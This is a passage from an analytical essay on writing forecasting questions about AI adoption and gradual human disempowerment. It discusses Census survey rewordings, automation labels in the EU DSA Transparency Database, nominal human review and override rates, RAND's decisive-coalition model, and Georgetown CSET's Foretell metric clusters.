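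A forecaster who gave this a 3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0009 if the platform chose No and 0.94 if it chose Yes. Someone who bought No for 97 cents in a prediction market would either gain 3 cents or lose the 97 cents. Both could have been right about how fast AI was spreading and still have lost because the questionnaire changed.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to quote the Bureau's wording in the resolution criteria and accept no other. This keeps the meaning of the forecasting question fixed but may leave it without an answer. The government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Bureau had dropped the old wording by the time the survey resumed, so there is no December figure for that wording. The criteria could fall back on the last published figure, which would resolve the question as No. Using a figure three months old does little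 harm here. But for a question about 2030, the last figure could be five years old, and forecasters would mostly be guessing how soon the Bureau would rewrite its survey.

A bridging rule converts figures under the new wording into their equivalents under the old one. To write such a rule, someone has to estimate how much of the jump came from the wording. If the old series had continued on Poleg's trend, it would have stood at about 10.5% in mid-November, when the new one started at 17.3%. These are rough figures, but they allow two obvious rules:

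| Rule | Calculation | Equivalent of 15% under the new wording | When the series reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 15 + (17.3 − 10.5) | 21.8% | Late July 2026 |
| Multiply by the ratio | 15 × (17.3 ÷ 10.5) | 24.7% | 1 November 2026 |

Both rules are reasonable, but their results differ by about three months. The ratio also varies between firms. Among those with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rise from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, which is two and a half times as high. The Bureau could have settled this by testing both wordings on similar firms for a few months, but the two national series don't overlap. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg keeps the two series separate and attributes the jump to the new definition.

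The platform could instead annul the question, which means cancelling it without scoring anyone. This takes little work and doesn't penalize forecasters for the Bureau's decision. But the forecasters lose their work, and in a market a refund doesn't compensate traders for the months their money was tied up. Annulment may also distort a platform's record. Statisticians are more likely to rewrite survey questions about things that are changing quickly, so the platform would tend to lose the forecasting questions on which forecasters most needed testing.

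A named judge can deal with changes that nobody foresaw. In this case the judge could have said Yes, because the official estimate of firms using AI was above 15%, or No, because the new wording accounted for most of the rise. Forecasters would therefore be predicting the judge's opinion, as they would a resolution council's. The platform would also need a judge who was still available when the question closed and willing to answer objections from the losing side.

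For a question lasting a year or so, the best of these options is probably to quote the survey's wording and fall back on the last figure, because everyone can see in advance how that works. A question lasting a decade also needs a judge, whose written instructions are to stay as close to the quoted wording as the data allow and to annul the question if no conversion is credible.

### The second rewording

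Criteria that require a survey's exact wording can be too strict, as the Bureau's next change shows. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Within three weeks the Bureau was asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Criteria that accepted only the previous wording would have stopped applying on 19 October, although the survey still covered the same technology. Resolution criteria should therefore accept a new name for the technology but not a change in the uses covered.

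Even the change of name may have affected the answers. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the results on either side of it:

| Answer | Last survey asking about "AI" | First survey asking about "SI" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the rise makes the trend ambiguous. The published share fell slightly, while the share among firms that answered yes or no rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the following survey, the published share was 25.0%.

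A new legal definition of AI may cause a larger break in the survey data. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order keeps the existing definition for now but starts work on a new one. If the new definition covered only more advanced systems and the Bureau adopted it, some firms would stop counting as users even if they used the same tools as before.

### What a share of firms leaves out

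A firm of any size counts as one user, whether one employee drafts emails with AI or every department depends on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. Suppose a town has nine shops of five people each and one insurer with 500. If only the insurer uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use it, but that 10% employs 92% of the workers.

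Weighting by employment accounts for firm size but not for how much each firm uses AI. All 500 of the insurer's employees count even if only one underwriter uses it. Adoption can be widespread even when firms depend on AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

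The opposite problem arises later, when a share approaches 100% and can't rise much further. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 small businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, but only about 15% of all the businesses surveyed had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners aren't typical of American small business, but among firms like theirs, adoption can rise by at most 14 more points, while full integration could rise by about 85. A forecast that adoption will still be above 80% in 2030 would very likely be correct, but it wouldn't show whether those firms could still operate without AI.

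The Census series, at 25%, is far from that ceiling. Sectors may reach it at different times, since the Bureau found in spring 2026 that about 40% of information firms used AI, compared with only 14% of retailers. For a question about dependence, the employment effects of AI would be more useful than either figure. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to move questions about AI's effect on a firm's number of employees into the regular questionnaire. The answers would better distinguish firms that use AI from firms that have replaced people with it.

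Firms, like individual workers, may also not realise how much of their software contains AI, and the person filling in the form for a large company may not know which tools other departments use. If every firm that answered "do not know" in the first SI survey used AI, the true share was 38.1%, not the published 24.2%. That assumption is extreme, but the 13.9-point gap is more than half the published figure. Some firms that answered "no" may also have been using AI without realising it.

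The choice of survey matters even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census series with two others. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people around the world, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI. Ramp's index, which counts businesses on its own platform that paid for an AI product during the month, stood at 55.9% in September 2026. "Do most firms use AI?" would resolve as Yes by either of these measures and No by the Census figure. Benaich points out that the three series describe different populations and can't be averaged into a single rate.

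### A nine-year question about automation

An alternative to counting firms is to ask about automation itself. Metaculus' *How much will the average degree of automation change for key US professions* (2021), which opened in January of that year, measures change from December 2020 to several later dates. Its likely data source is O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. In O\*NET's "degree of automation" item, workers rate how automated their job is on a five-point scale.

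A rating like this measures how automated a job is, which a count of firms misses, but its meaning can change even if the question doesn't. A bookkeeper who called her job "highly automated" in 2020 may have been thinking of spreadsheets. If AI does most of the work by 2029, she might give the same answer because her idea of a highly automated job has changed too. O\*NET also updates occupations in batches, so an average across several professions can mix recent ratings with years-old ones.

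Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on 14 April 2025 and now lists the question as waiting to be resolved, which is scheduled for 31 December 2029. If the Labor Department changes its scale or redefines the professions before 2029, forecasters can no longer update their forecasts, and Metaculus will have to decide whether the new ratings are comparable with those of 2020. Such a change is quite possible over nine years, given that the Census Bureau has used three wordings for its AI question in about three years.

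## The share of decisions made by algorithms: European content moderation

The European Union has more detailed data on the automation of content moderation than a survey can provide. When an online platform removes a post, hides it or closes an account, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give the user a "statement of reasons". The platform must also send a copy, including whether software made the decision, to the public DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Kulveit and co-authors propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Most moderation decisions are minor, but public records of who or what made each decision are rare.

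In early September 2026 the European Commission's counter showed that 367 platforms had submitted 3.8 billion statements about content moderation decisions over the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

### What platforms report

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, its technical instructions for platforms, requires two fields about automation in every statement. In the first, the platform answers yes or no to whether automated means detected the content. In the second, it classifies the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The instructions don't define these options, so if software recommends a removal and an employee clicks to confirm it, a platform could defensibly choose "partially automated" or "not automated".

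Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Five of them reported the following:

| Platform | Statements filed | How the platform classified its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated |
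| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated, even partially |

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) gives figures for the other three platforms from the database's first hundred days. YouTube marked 28% of its statements as fully automated in detection and decision. LinkedIn mostly reported that software found the content and a person decided what to do about it. Snapchat reported no automation in 74% of cases.

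Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports on the same moderation, and these often contradict the database. Facebook's report for part of 2023 counted 46.7 million automatic removals, 94% of the total, yet Facebook marked no decision in the database as fully automated in either period. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check the software's accuracy. According to the 2023 audit, that label is wrong because nobody takes part in the individual removals. If Meta relabelled all its statements as fully automated, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would rise by 38 percentage points, even if its moderation stayed the same.

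Pinterest also reports very high levels of full automation in its transparency report, but hardly any in the database. In its 2023 report, X attributed 74% of its two million actions on accounts to automated means, yet it reported using no automation in every statement it filed during the database's first hundred days. In late 2025, X still reported that people had made practically all the decisions in its statements on the same day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

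Many decisions are missing from the database. YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2025 lists 30 million actions YouTube took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database has only 170,000 of them. Even when the totals are close, the share of decisions recorded as automated can differ widely. For advertisements on YouTube, the totals are within 2% of each other, but the automated shares differ by about 50 percentage points.

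The Commission standardised the transparency reports from July 2025, partly to make such comparisons easier, but the contradictions remained. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether they come from mistakes, different methods of counting or different readings of the rules. They also can't tell which source is more accurate, because the platforms write both. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, concludes that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. The Commission's counter shows a share of less than half. The two cover different platforms and dates, and the gap may also depend on how each treats "partially automated" decisions.

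### Drafting a question on the database

A question writer could ask, "What percentage of the statements of reasons that platforms submit to the DSA Transparency Database between 1 January and 30 June 2028 will have 'fully automated' in the decision field?"

This question would be fairly easy to resolve. The Commission revised many of the database's categories in July 2025, but its list of changes doesn't include the automation fields, so they have been more stable than the Census Bureau's question about AI. The counter on the front page covers a rolling 180 days, so anyone who checked it a week late would see a different period. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the daily files stay online for 540 days and the dashboard covers five years, but that both periods may change. The criteria should therefore name the dashboard first and the daily files as a fallback. They should also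 specify the live site, because the Commission runs a test copy with a nearly identical front page.

The criteria also need to specify which date determines whether a decision falls within the period. Platforms often file late. In the second half of 2025, the median delay was 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X. Using the submission date lets the question resolve promptly, but a backlog could move millions of decisions into or out of the period.

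The bigger problem is that forecasters would largely be predicting how one service, Google Shopping, fills in its statements. It filed 68% of all statements in the database's first hundred days. Maynard, who built a public tool for querying the database, reports in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping still files a large majority, almost entirely about product listings. He warns that almost any total across platforms "is really just measuring Google Shopping".

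Restricting the question to TikTok would avoid this problem, but TikTok's figure is already 91% and can't rise much further. The question could instead combine fully and partially automated decisions, as Trujillo and colleagues do when they compare the database with the transparency reports, so that Meta's choice of label would make no difference. But in late 2023 at least 90% of statements from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest already fell into one of those two categories, so the combined figure couldn't rise much either.

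The platforms would also control the outcome. If a regulator capped the share of fully automated decisions, a platform could comply by paying someone to approve removals in batches and marking the removals "partially automated".

### A million spam removals and a thousand rulings

Even if platforms labeled every decision honestly, the share made by software would count minor and major decisions equally. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000,000 spam posts in a year, while its staff make 1,000 major decisions, such as whether to ban a politician or close a business's account. Software has made 99.9% of the 1,001,000 decisions. If the platform then hands every major decision to software, the share rises by only 0.1 percentage points, to 100%.

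Ordinary changes in the amount of spam could hide even that. If spam halves in the same year that software takes over half the rulings, software makes 500,500 of 501,000 decisions. The published figure would still be 99.9%, although the platform had automated 500 of its most important decisions.

Giving each decision a weight would make the share more sensitive:

Weighted automated share = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

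Here wᵢ is the weight of decision i, and aᵢ is 1 if software made it and 0 if a person did. The weights below are invented, but they show how much the share depends on the choice of weights.

| Weight by | Each spam removal | Each ruling | Share when staff make all rulings | Share when software makes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Stakes, as a panel scores them | 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 75% |
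| People affected | 5 | 20,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Reversibility, as hours to undo a mistake | 1 | 250 | 80% | 90% |

Weighting decisions by their stakes comes closest to measuring what people worry about, but the result depends on how the panel scores those stakes. If the panel thought a ruling mattered 100 times as much as a spam removal rather than 1,000 times, the starting share would be 91% instead of 50%.

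Weighting decisions by the number of people affected would be less subjective. Platforms know how many people have seen each post, but the database has no field for that number. This weighting would also treat a warning label on a celebrity's video as more important than closing a trader's account that supports one family.

Reversibility matters most for gradual disempowerment, since a loss of influence is worse if people can't undo it. The database has some relevant data, because platforms enter an end date for temporary restrictions and leave it blank for indefinite ones. But duration is an imperfect guide to reversibility, since a platform can restore an indefinitely removed post within minutes of an appeal, while a candidate suspended for a week just before an election can't get that week of campaigning back. Reversals are common, at least among decisions that users contest. Commission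 figures reported by Stieffatre for the news agency Agence Europe show that platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions contested over two years. The figures don't measure how much harm remained after those reversals.

A simpler solution is to exclude spam and ask only about important decisions. In the example, the share made by staff would then fall from 100% to zero as software took over. The database allows a rough version of this because platforms mark which statements concern closing an account. That category would still mix important decisions with routine ones. In late 2023, account restrictions made up 57% of Facebook's statements, and many of those accounts were presumably fake. A question writer would need platforms to identify the accounts of, for example, established businesses and elected officials, which the current form doesn't require.

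### Human review in name only

A platform could involve a person in every important decision and still hand control to software. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 proposed account closures a month. In 2026 she reads each user's posts and rejects 80 of the closures. By 2030 she has ten times as many cases, sees the software's recommendation beside a "confirm" button, and rejects one closure in every thousand. In both years the platform can truthfully say that a human decided. But the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that people reject, has fallen from 8% to 0.1%, and the database has no field for recording it.

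Written reasons don't solve this, because software can write them or the employee can copy them from a template. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) lists ten questions that a decision record should answer and finds that the database's format fully covers four. In 18 of the 25 real statements he examined, each from a different platform, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes, an independent researcher, checked the coding, so the exact count is uncertain. He also notes that a false record can pass every automatic check of its format. Citing the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, he adds that the law may need a way for officials to show that they didn't simply adopt a machine's output.

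Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule through token human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

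The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that tells lenders how likely someone is to repay by giving them a score. A bank had refused a person a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision while it had only supplied information. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

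This ruling would change how automated decisions are counted. If loan officers sign every refusal but refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores, the ruling suggests that the scores should count as the decisions, even though the bank can describe every refusal as a human decision. Article 22's requirement of a significant effect would also exclude most spam removals, which helps with the counting problem. However, the court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many such decisions they make. A question writer would have to choose a threshold, such as 95% agreement between the score and the final decision, and find someone to collect the data.

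### Better software or more deference?

A threshold for agreement is the same as a threshold for the override rate, and a low override rate has two very different explanations. The software may have improved, leaving reviewers with less to correct, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, then:

Override rate = software's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

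Here are two ways in which an override rate of 8% could fall to 2%:

| | Software's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Software improves | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers defer | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The override rate alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, although wrong decisions are sixteen times as common in the last row.

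The transparency reports include the software's accuracy, but Trujillo and colleagues find some of the figures hard to interpret. YouTube, for example, reported that its software found 0.15% of the violations in users' content and 99.96% of those in advertisements. Accuracy figures could also be circular. If a platform measures accuracy by how often its reviewers agree with the software, the reported accuracy will rise when reviewers stop checking, even if the software hasn't improved.

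The planted-error test for rubber-stamping could separate the two explanations. An auditor would insert, for example, 200 recommendations known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers catch about 160, they are still checking and the software has probably improved. If they catch about 40, they are deferring. A sample of 200 is large enough to distinguish these cases, since catching 40 would imply a true rate of roughly 14 to 26%. Dividing the override rate by the share caught then estimates the software's error rate, which in the last row is 2% ÷ 20% = 10%.

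The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them as tests. The auditor has to block any planted errors that reviewers miss before they take effect, so that no real user loses an account. An outsider should choose the errors, because a platform could plant obvious ones and report an excellent result.

Reversals on appeal can't replace this test, because users choose which decisions to contest and the people handling the appeals may rely on the same software. Stieffatre reports that independent bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Users cared enough about these disputes to take them to an outside body, so the figure is weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of decisions that nobody contested.

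### Asking executives

Most business decisions have no equivalent of the DSA database. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts and then wrote question EX30, about AI systems that make purchases autonomously. Resolving it depends on executives' statements and surveys. The question resembles another metric that Kulveit and co-authors propose, the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.

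Unlike moderation decisions, purchases have prices, so a question writer could weight them by money spent instead of appointing a panel to score their importance. A company's order for a new factory would then count for more than a million orders for printer paper.

The sources on procurement are weaker than those on content moderation. A platform has to file a statement for each moderation decision, and researchers can compare the totals with its transparency reports. An executive who says that AI "handles procurement" may mean that it chooses suppliers and pays them, or that it fills in order forms for a manager to sign. Executives also have reason to exaggerate AI's autonomy if their company sells it, or to stress that a person approved a bad purchase if they face a lawsuit over it. Surveys make the answers more comparable, but as with AI adoption, the results depend heavily on who is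 asked and how. Nominal review is a problem here too, since the manager who signs the orders may never reject one.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how useful EX30's answer would be. Eight superforecasters were asked about 23 questions, 13 from the paper's own project and 10 popular ones from forecasting platforms. The questions were then ranked by value of information, which is how far the answer to one question is expected to move a forecaster's belief about another. EX30 came 20th, the lowest of the project's own questions.

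That poor result doesn't rule out using the question for gradual disempowerment. The other belief in this exercise was the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and autonomous purchasing could reduce people's economic influence without making extinction more likely. The measure also depends on how likely forecasters think an event is, so a question can rank low either because its answer would hardly change anyone's mind or because everyone already expects the same answer.

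### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux's model for RAND starts from who has the power to determine an outcome, rather than who made each decision. As in the company board example, its three measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the composition of the minimal ones. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to determine the outcome.

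Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, hear appeals against account closures and decide by majority. If the platform gives software some of their seats, the measures change as follows:

| Who votes | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size | Entirely human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana + Ben, Ana + Chloe, Ben + Chloe | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Ana, Ben, software | Ana + Ben, Ana + software, Ben + software | 2 | 1 of 3 |
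| Ana, software with two votes | Software alone | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Replacing Chloe with the software changes who is in the minimal coalitions, but not their number or size. If the software also gets Ben's vote, it can decide every appeal alone, even though a person still sits on the panel. One model would have the same control if two separate copies of it held those seats and always voted alike, but counting the panel's members would not show this.

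Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose power. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decision-making roles, as when the platform dismisses Ben and Chloe and leaves Ana to decide alone. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach people. For example, if software chose which appeals the panel heard, Ana, Ben and Chloe would keep their votes but have no say over the appeals the software discarded.

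The model also formally defines an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Researchers can measure distance from that state, whereas an adoption figure gives them no such reference point. But a chief executive who could overrule everyone would also meet the definition, so a question about AI would have to specify who belongs to the final coalition.

Nominal review is a problem here too. If Ana and Ben can outvote the software but never do, they have a decisive coalition under the rules but don't use it. The coalition still has value because they could start using it tomorrow, unless they have lost the skill or the time. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such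 as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. If a government set such a minimum, question writers could use it as an indicator threshold, though organisations could meet it by appointing people who always agree with the software.

A forecasting question built on this model might be, "On 31 December 2030, at how many of these eight platforms will employees be able to reverse an account closure without the agreement of any AI system?" The resolver would need each platform's written rules for appeals, a list of who or what holds each vote, and a record of which votes belong to the same AI model. They would also need to know who selects the cases and whether employees have the technical access to restore an account themselves. Override rates and results from tests with planted errors would show whether employees use the power they have.

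Platforms don't publish this information in a common format. The most plausible source is the annual independent audit that the DSA already requires of very large platforms. Auditors can inspect internal procedures and could report their findings in a standard table. Counting procedures would be much easier than counting billions of decisions, and a surge in spam wouldn't affect the result. Until auditors or a regulator agree to publish such a table, question writers will have to rely on whatever the platforms choose to disclose.

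## Many metrics read together: Georgetown's Foretell project

The argument for asking many small questions about a large concern, and reading the forecasts together, is that any single measure can mislead. Labour's share of income can fall because business owners reclassify their salaries, and the share of firms using AI can jump because the Census Bureau rewrites a question. A dozen unrelated measures are much less likely to all mislead in the same direction.

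Tetlock (2015) presented this idea to a seminar of scientists and technologists in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Whether China will become more aggressive is too vague for a forecasting tournament, because nobody can say precisely what would count. Forecasters can instead predict whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash around disputed islands, or how much China will spend on defence. No single answer would show much about China's intentions, but Tetlock hoped that each would contribute a little and that together they could shift the debate. Ideally, opposing camps would each nominate ten or twenty questions and say how far an unwelcome answer would change their minds.

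Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the seminar, objected that China might have a separate reason for each clash, so a run of them wouldn't necessarily mean that it would act more aggressively on something big. Tetlock accepted this and claimed only that the answers would shift the probabilities one way or the other.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, also want the questions in a cluster to be diverse. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggest asking about who controls an island in the South China Sea, China's economic growth in 2023 and the African audience for Chinese state television. If only the forecast for the island rose, the US Navy would want to know, but the wider debate should hardly change. If all the forecasts moved in the same direction, the United States might want to reconsider its strategy.

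### From scenarios to metrics

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of this on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting platform it launched in 2020. By October of that year, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields.

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the method using three scenarios for 2025. The scenarios first appeared that June in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020). In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry booms, and the industry falls out with the Pentagon. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms with a remote, global workforce. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy deteriorates and the AI industry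 relies more on defence money. CSET left out a scenario with falling tensions and a declining AI industry after experts advised that it was unlikely.

The researchers broke each scenario into predictors, which are nearer trends that would lead to it, and chose metrics for each predictor. For rising tension between the United States and China, they used four metrics:

- the value of trade between the two countries
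- the percentage of O visas, which the US gives to people of extraordinary ability, that go to Chinese nationals
- the percentage of Americans with an unfavourable view of China
- the number of times Japan's air force responds to Chinese military aircraft

Forecasters saw each metric's past values and predicted its future ones. Foretell asked only how far each metric would depart from its past values, whereas Tetlock had wanted to know how strongly each answer should change people's minds about the larger question.

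### The arithmetic of trend departure

Page and colleagues call this distance the trend departure:

Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ size of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The projection comes from exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends a series' past trend and gives recent values more weight. The confidence interval is the range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time if the past pattern continues. A metric that has moved smoothly has a narrow interval, so it scores highly after a modest departure from the projection, while an erratic metric has to land much further from its projection to get the same score.

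Here is the calculation for trade between the United States and China, in billions of dollars. The formula also works for past years if you use the actual value instead of the forecast.

| Year | Projection | Actual or forecast | Shortfall | Interval | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 669 | 560 (actual) | 109 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 647 | 505 (crowd forecast) | 142 | 156 | 0.9 |

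The scores are positive because falling trade is a sign of rising tension. The 2021 forecast is further below its projection in dollars, but it scores lower because the unusual 2019 figure widened the interval.

The other three metrics scored 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Japanese airspace. A simple average of the four gives a tension score of 0.6, but other weights are just as defensible:

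| Weights | Trade (0.9) | Visas (1.1) | Opinion (0.5) | Airspace (0) | Tension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Trade matters most | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Airspace matters most | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

Page and colleagues give the first two rows. The third row represents someone who thinks military activity is the best sign of tension, and its score is half that of someone who would rather watch trade. The crowd expected no metric to move towards lower tension, so all three scores are positive and the weights here change only their size.

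Weights matter much more when someone combines predictors into a score for a whole scenario. These are the five predictors for which Foretell had forecasts, and the direction that each scenario requires:

| Predictor | Trend departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
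| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Up | Up | Down |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Not used | Up | Down |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | Not used | Up | Level or down |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They declined to average the predictors, arguing that this would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them without adding insight. The results of a simple average support that decision. With the sign reversed wherever a scenario requires a fall, Virtually Integrated scores about 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. The scenario the researchers thought least likely comes first, because the pandemic had pushed remote work so far above its trend that this one metric outweighs the other ten.

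### How the forecasts turned out

CSET later checked the first 16 metrics to resolve. For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. Divided by the interval of $151 billion, the crowd's forecast departed from the projection by −0.8 and the actual figure by −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5.

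Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. The crowd was closer on eight metrics and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

CSET advises caution about these results because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so late forecasters may have seen part of the answer. CSET recalculated the most doubtful cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference, so the small sample is the bigger problem. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, the crowd would win at least eight of eleven decided contests about 11% of the time.

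That calculation also treats the metrics as independent, but some clearly weren't. The crowd expected the Pentagon's AI contracts and AI grants to be well above trend, but both fell below trend. It expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both declined significantly. These four were among the crowd's biggest misses, but they may reflect only two mistakes, one about Pentagon spending on AI and one about facial recognition.

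The check covers only the crowd's accuracy on each metric. Forecasters could predict trade perfectly even if trade were a poor sign of tension.

Nobody can score the 2025 scenarios in the same way, because they had no resolution criteria. The early results were mixed. Trade in 2020 was below trend, consistent with rising tension, but it was level with 2019, whereas the crowd had expected a further fall. The Pentagon's below-trend spending on AI counted against both scenarios that Page and colleagues favoured. The AI industry has boomed since then, which rules out Domestic & Securitized. Tense Economic-Security Balance seems the closest of the three, but it also includes "deep divisions" between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and someone would have to judge how deep they were in 2025. CSET could have turned the scenarios into forecasting questions by appointing a panel in 2020 to make that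 judgement.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET's researchers had written those scenarios themselves. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), a study of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley, started instead from the views of 17 people in the military, industry and academia with a professional interest in the subject. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to worsen.

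Interviewers asked people what a better or worse relationship would look like. They also asked them to imagine that it had turned out better or worse than expected, and to give the most likely reasons. Page used the answers to identify two outcome measures, contracts and access to talent, and six factors that might affect them, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by technology workers. He then chose metrics for each. For protests, for example, the metric was the chance that employees at one of five big technology companies would hold an organised protest against its work for the Pentagon within a year.

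Page began with twenty metrics but dropped the one based on a geopolitical risk index, because the index's methodology changed substantially after Foretell published the question. A cluster can still be used after losing one question, which is an advantage over relying on a single series such as the Census Bureau's.

The 17 stakeholders forecast the remaining 19 metrics, and so did 382 people on Foretell. On three metrics, the optimists' forecasts differed significantly from those of the other stakeholders:

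| Metric | Optimists | Other stakeholders | Foretell crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of the five companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Their annual Pentagon contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd agreed with the less optimistic group each time. Page compares the crowd to a reliable third party whom both sides can ask to arbitrate. Its forecasts were useful, but they settled less than this comparison suggests. The study had 19 metrics and only 17 people, so about one significant difference would be likely to appear by chance at the usual 5% level. The crowd also sided with neither camp on some questions. It gave the employee protest a 25% chance, while the optimists gave it 38% and the others 56%. On two metrics for technology funding,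 the crowd's forecasts were probably higher because it had seen a quarter of strong data that came out after the stakeholders answered. The study ended once the forecasts had been compared, so it didn't test whether any of the stakeholders changed their minds.

No forecast could resolve the stakeholders' sharpest disagreement. Four of the ten optimists thought a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, but none of the seven other stakeholders did. Both groups could accept the same forecast of the companies' revenue and draw different conclusions from it. People can do the same with forecasts of AI adoption.

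Several stakeholders also named factors that were hard to measure at all, such as the regulation of AI and the Pentagon's culture.

### A steady decline scores zero

Trend departure has a more basic flaw as a measure of slow change. If human influence has been falling for years and keeps falling at the same rate, the projection already includes the decline, so the trend departure is zero.

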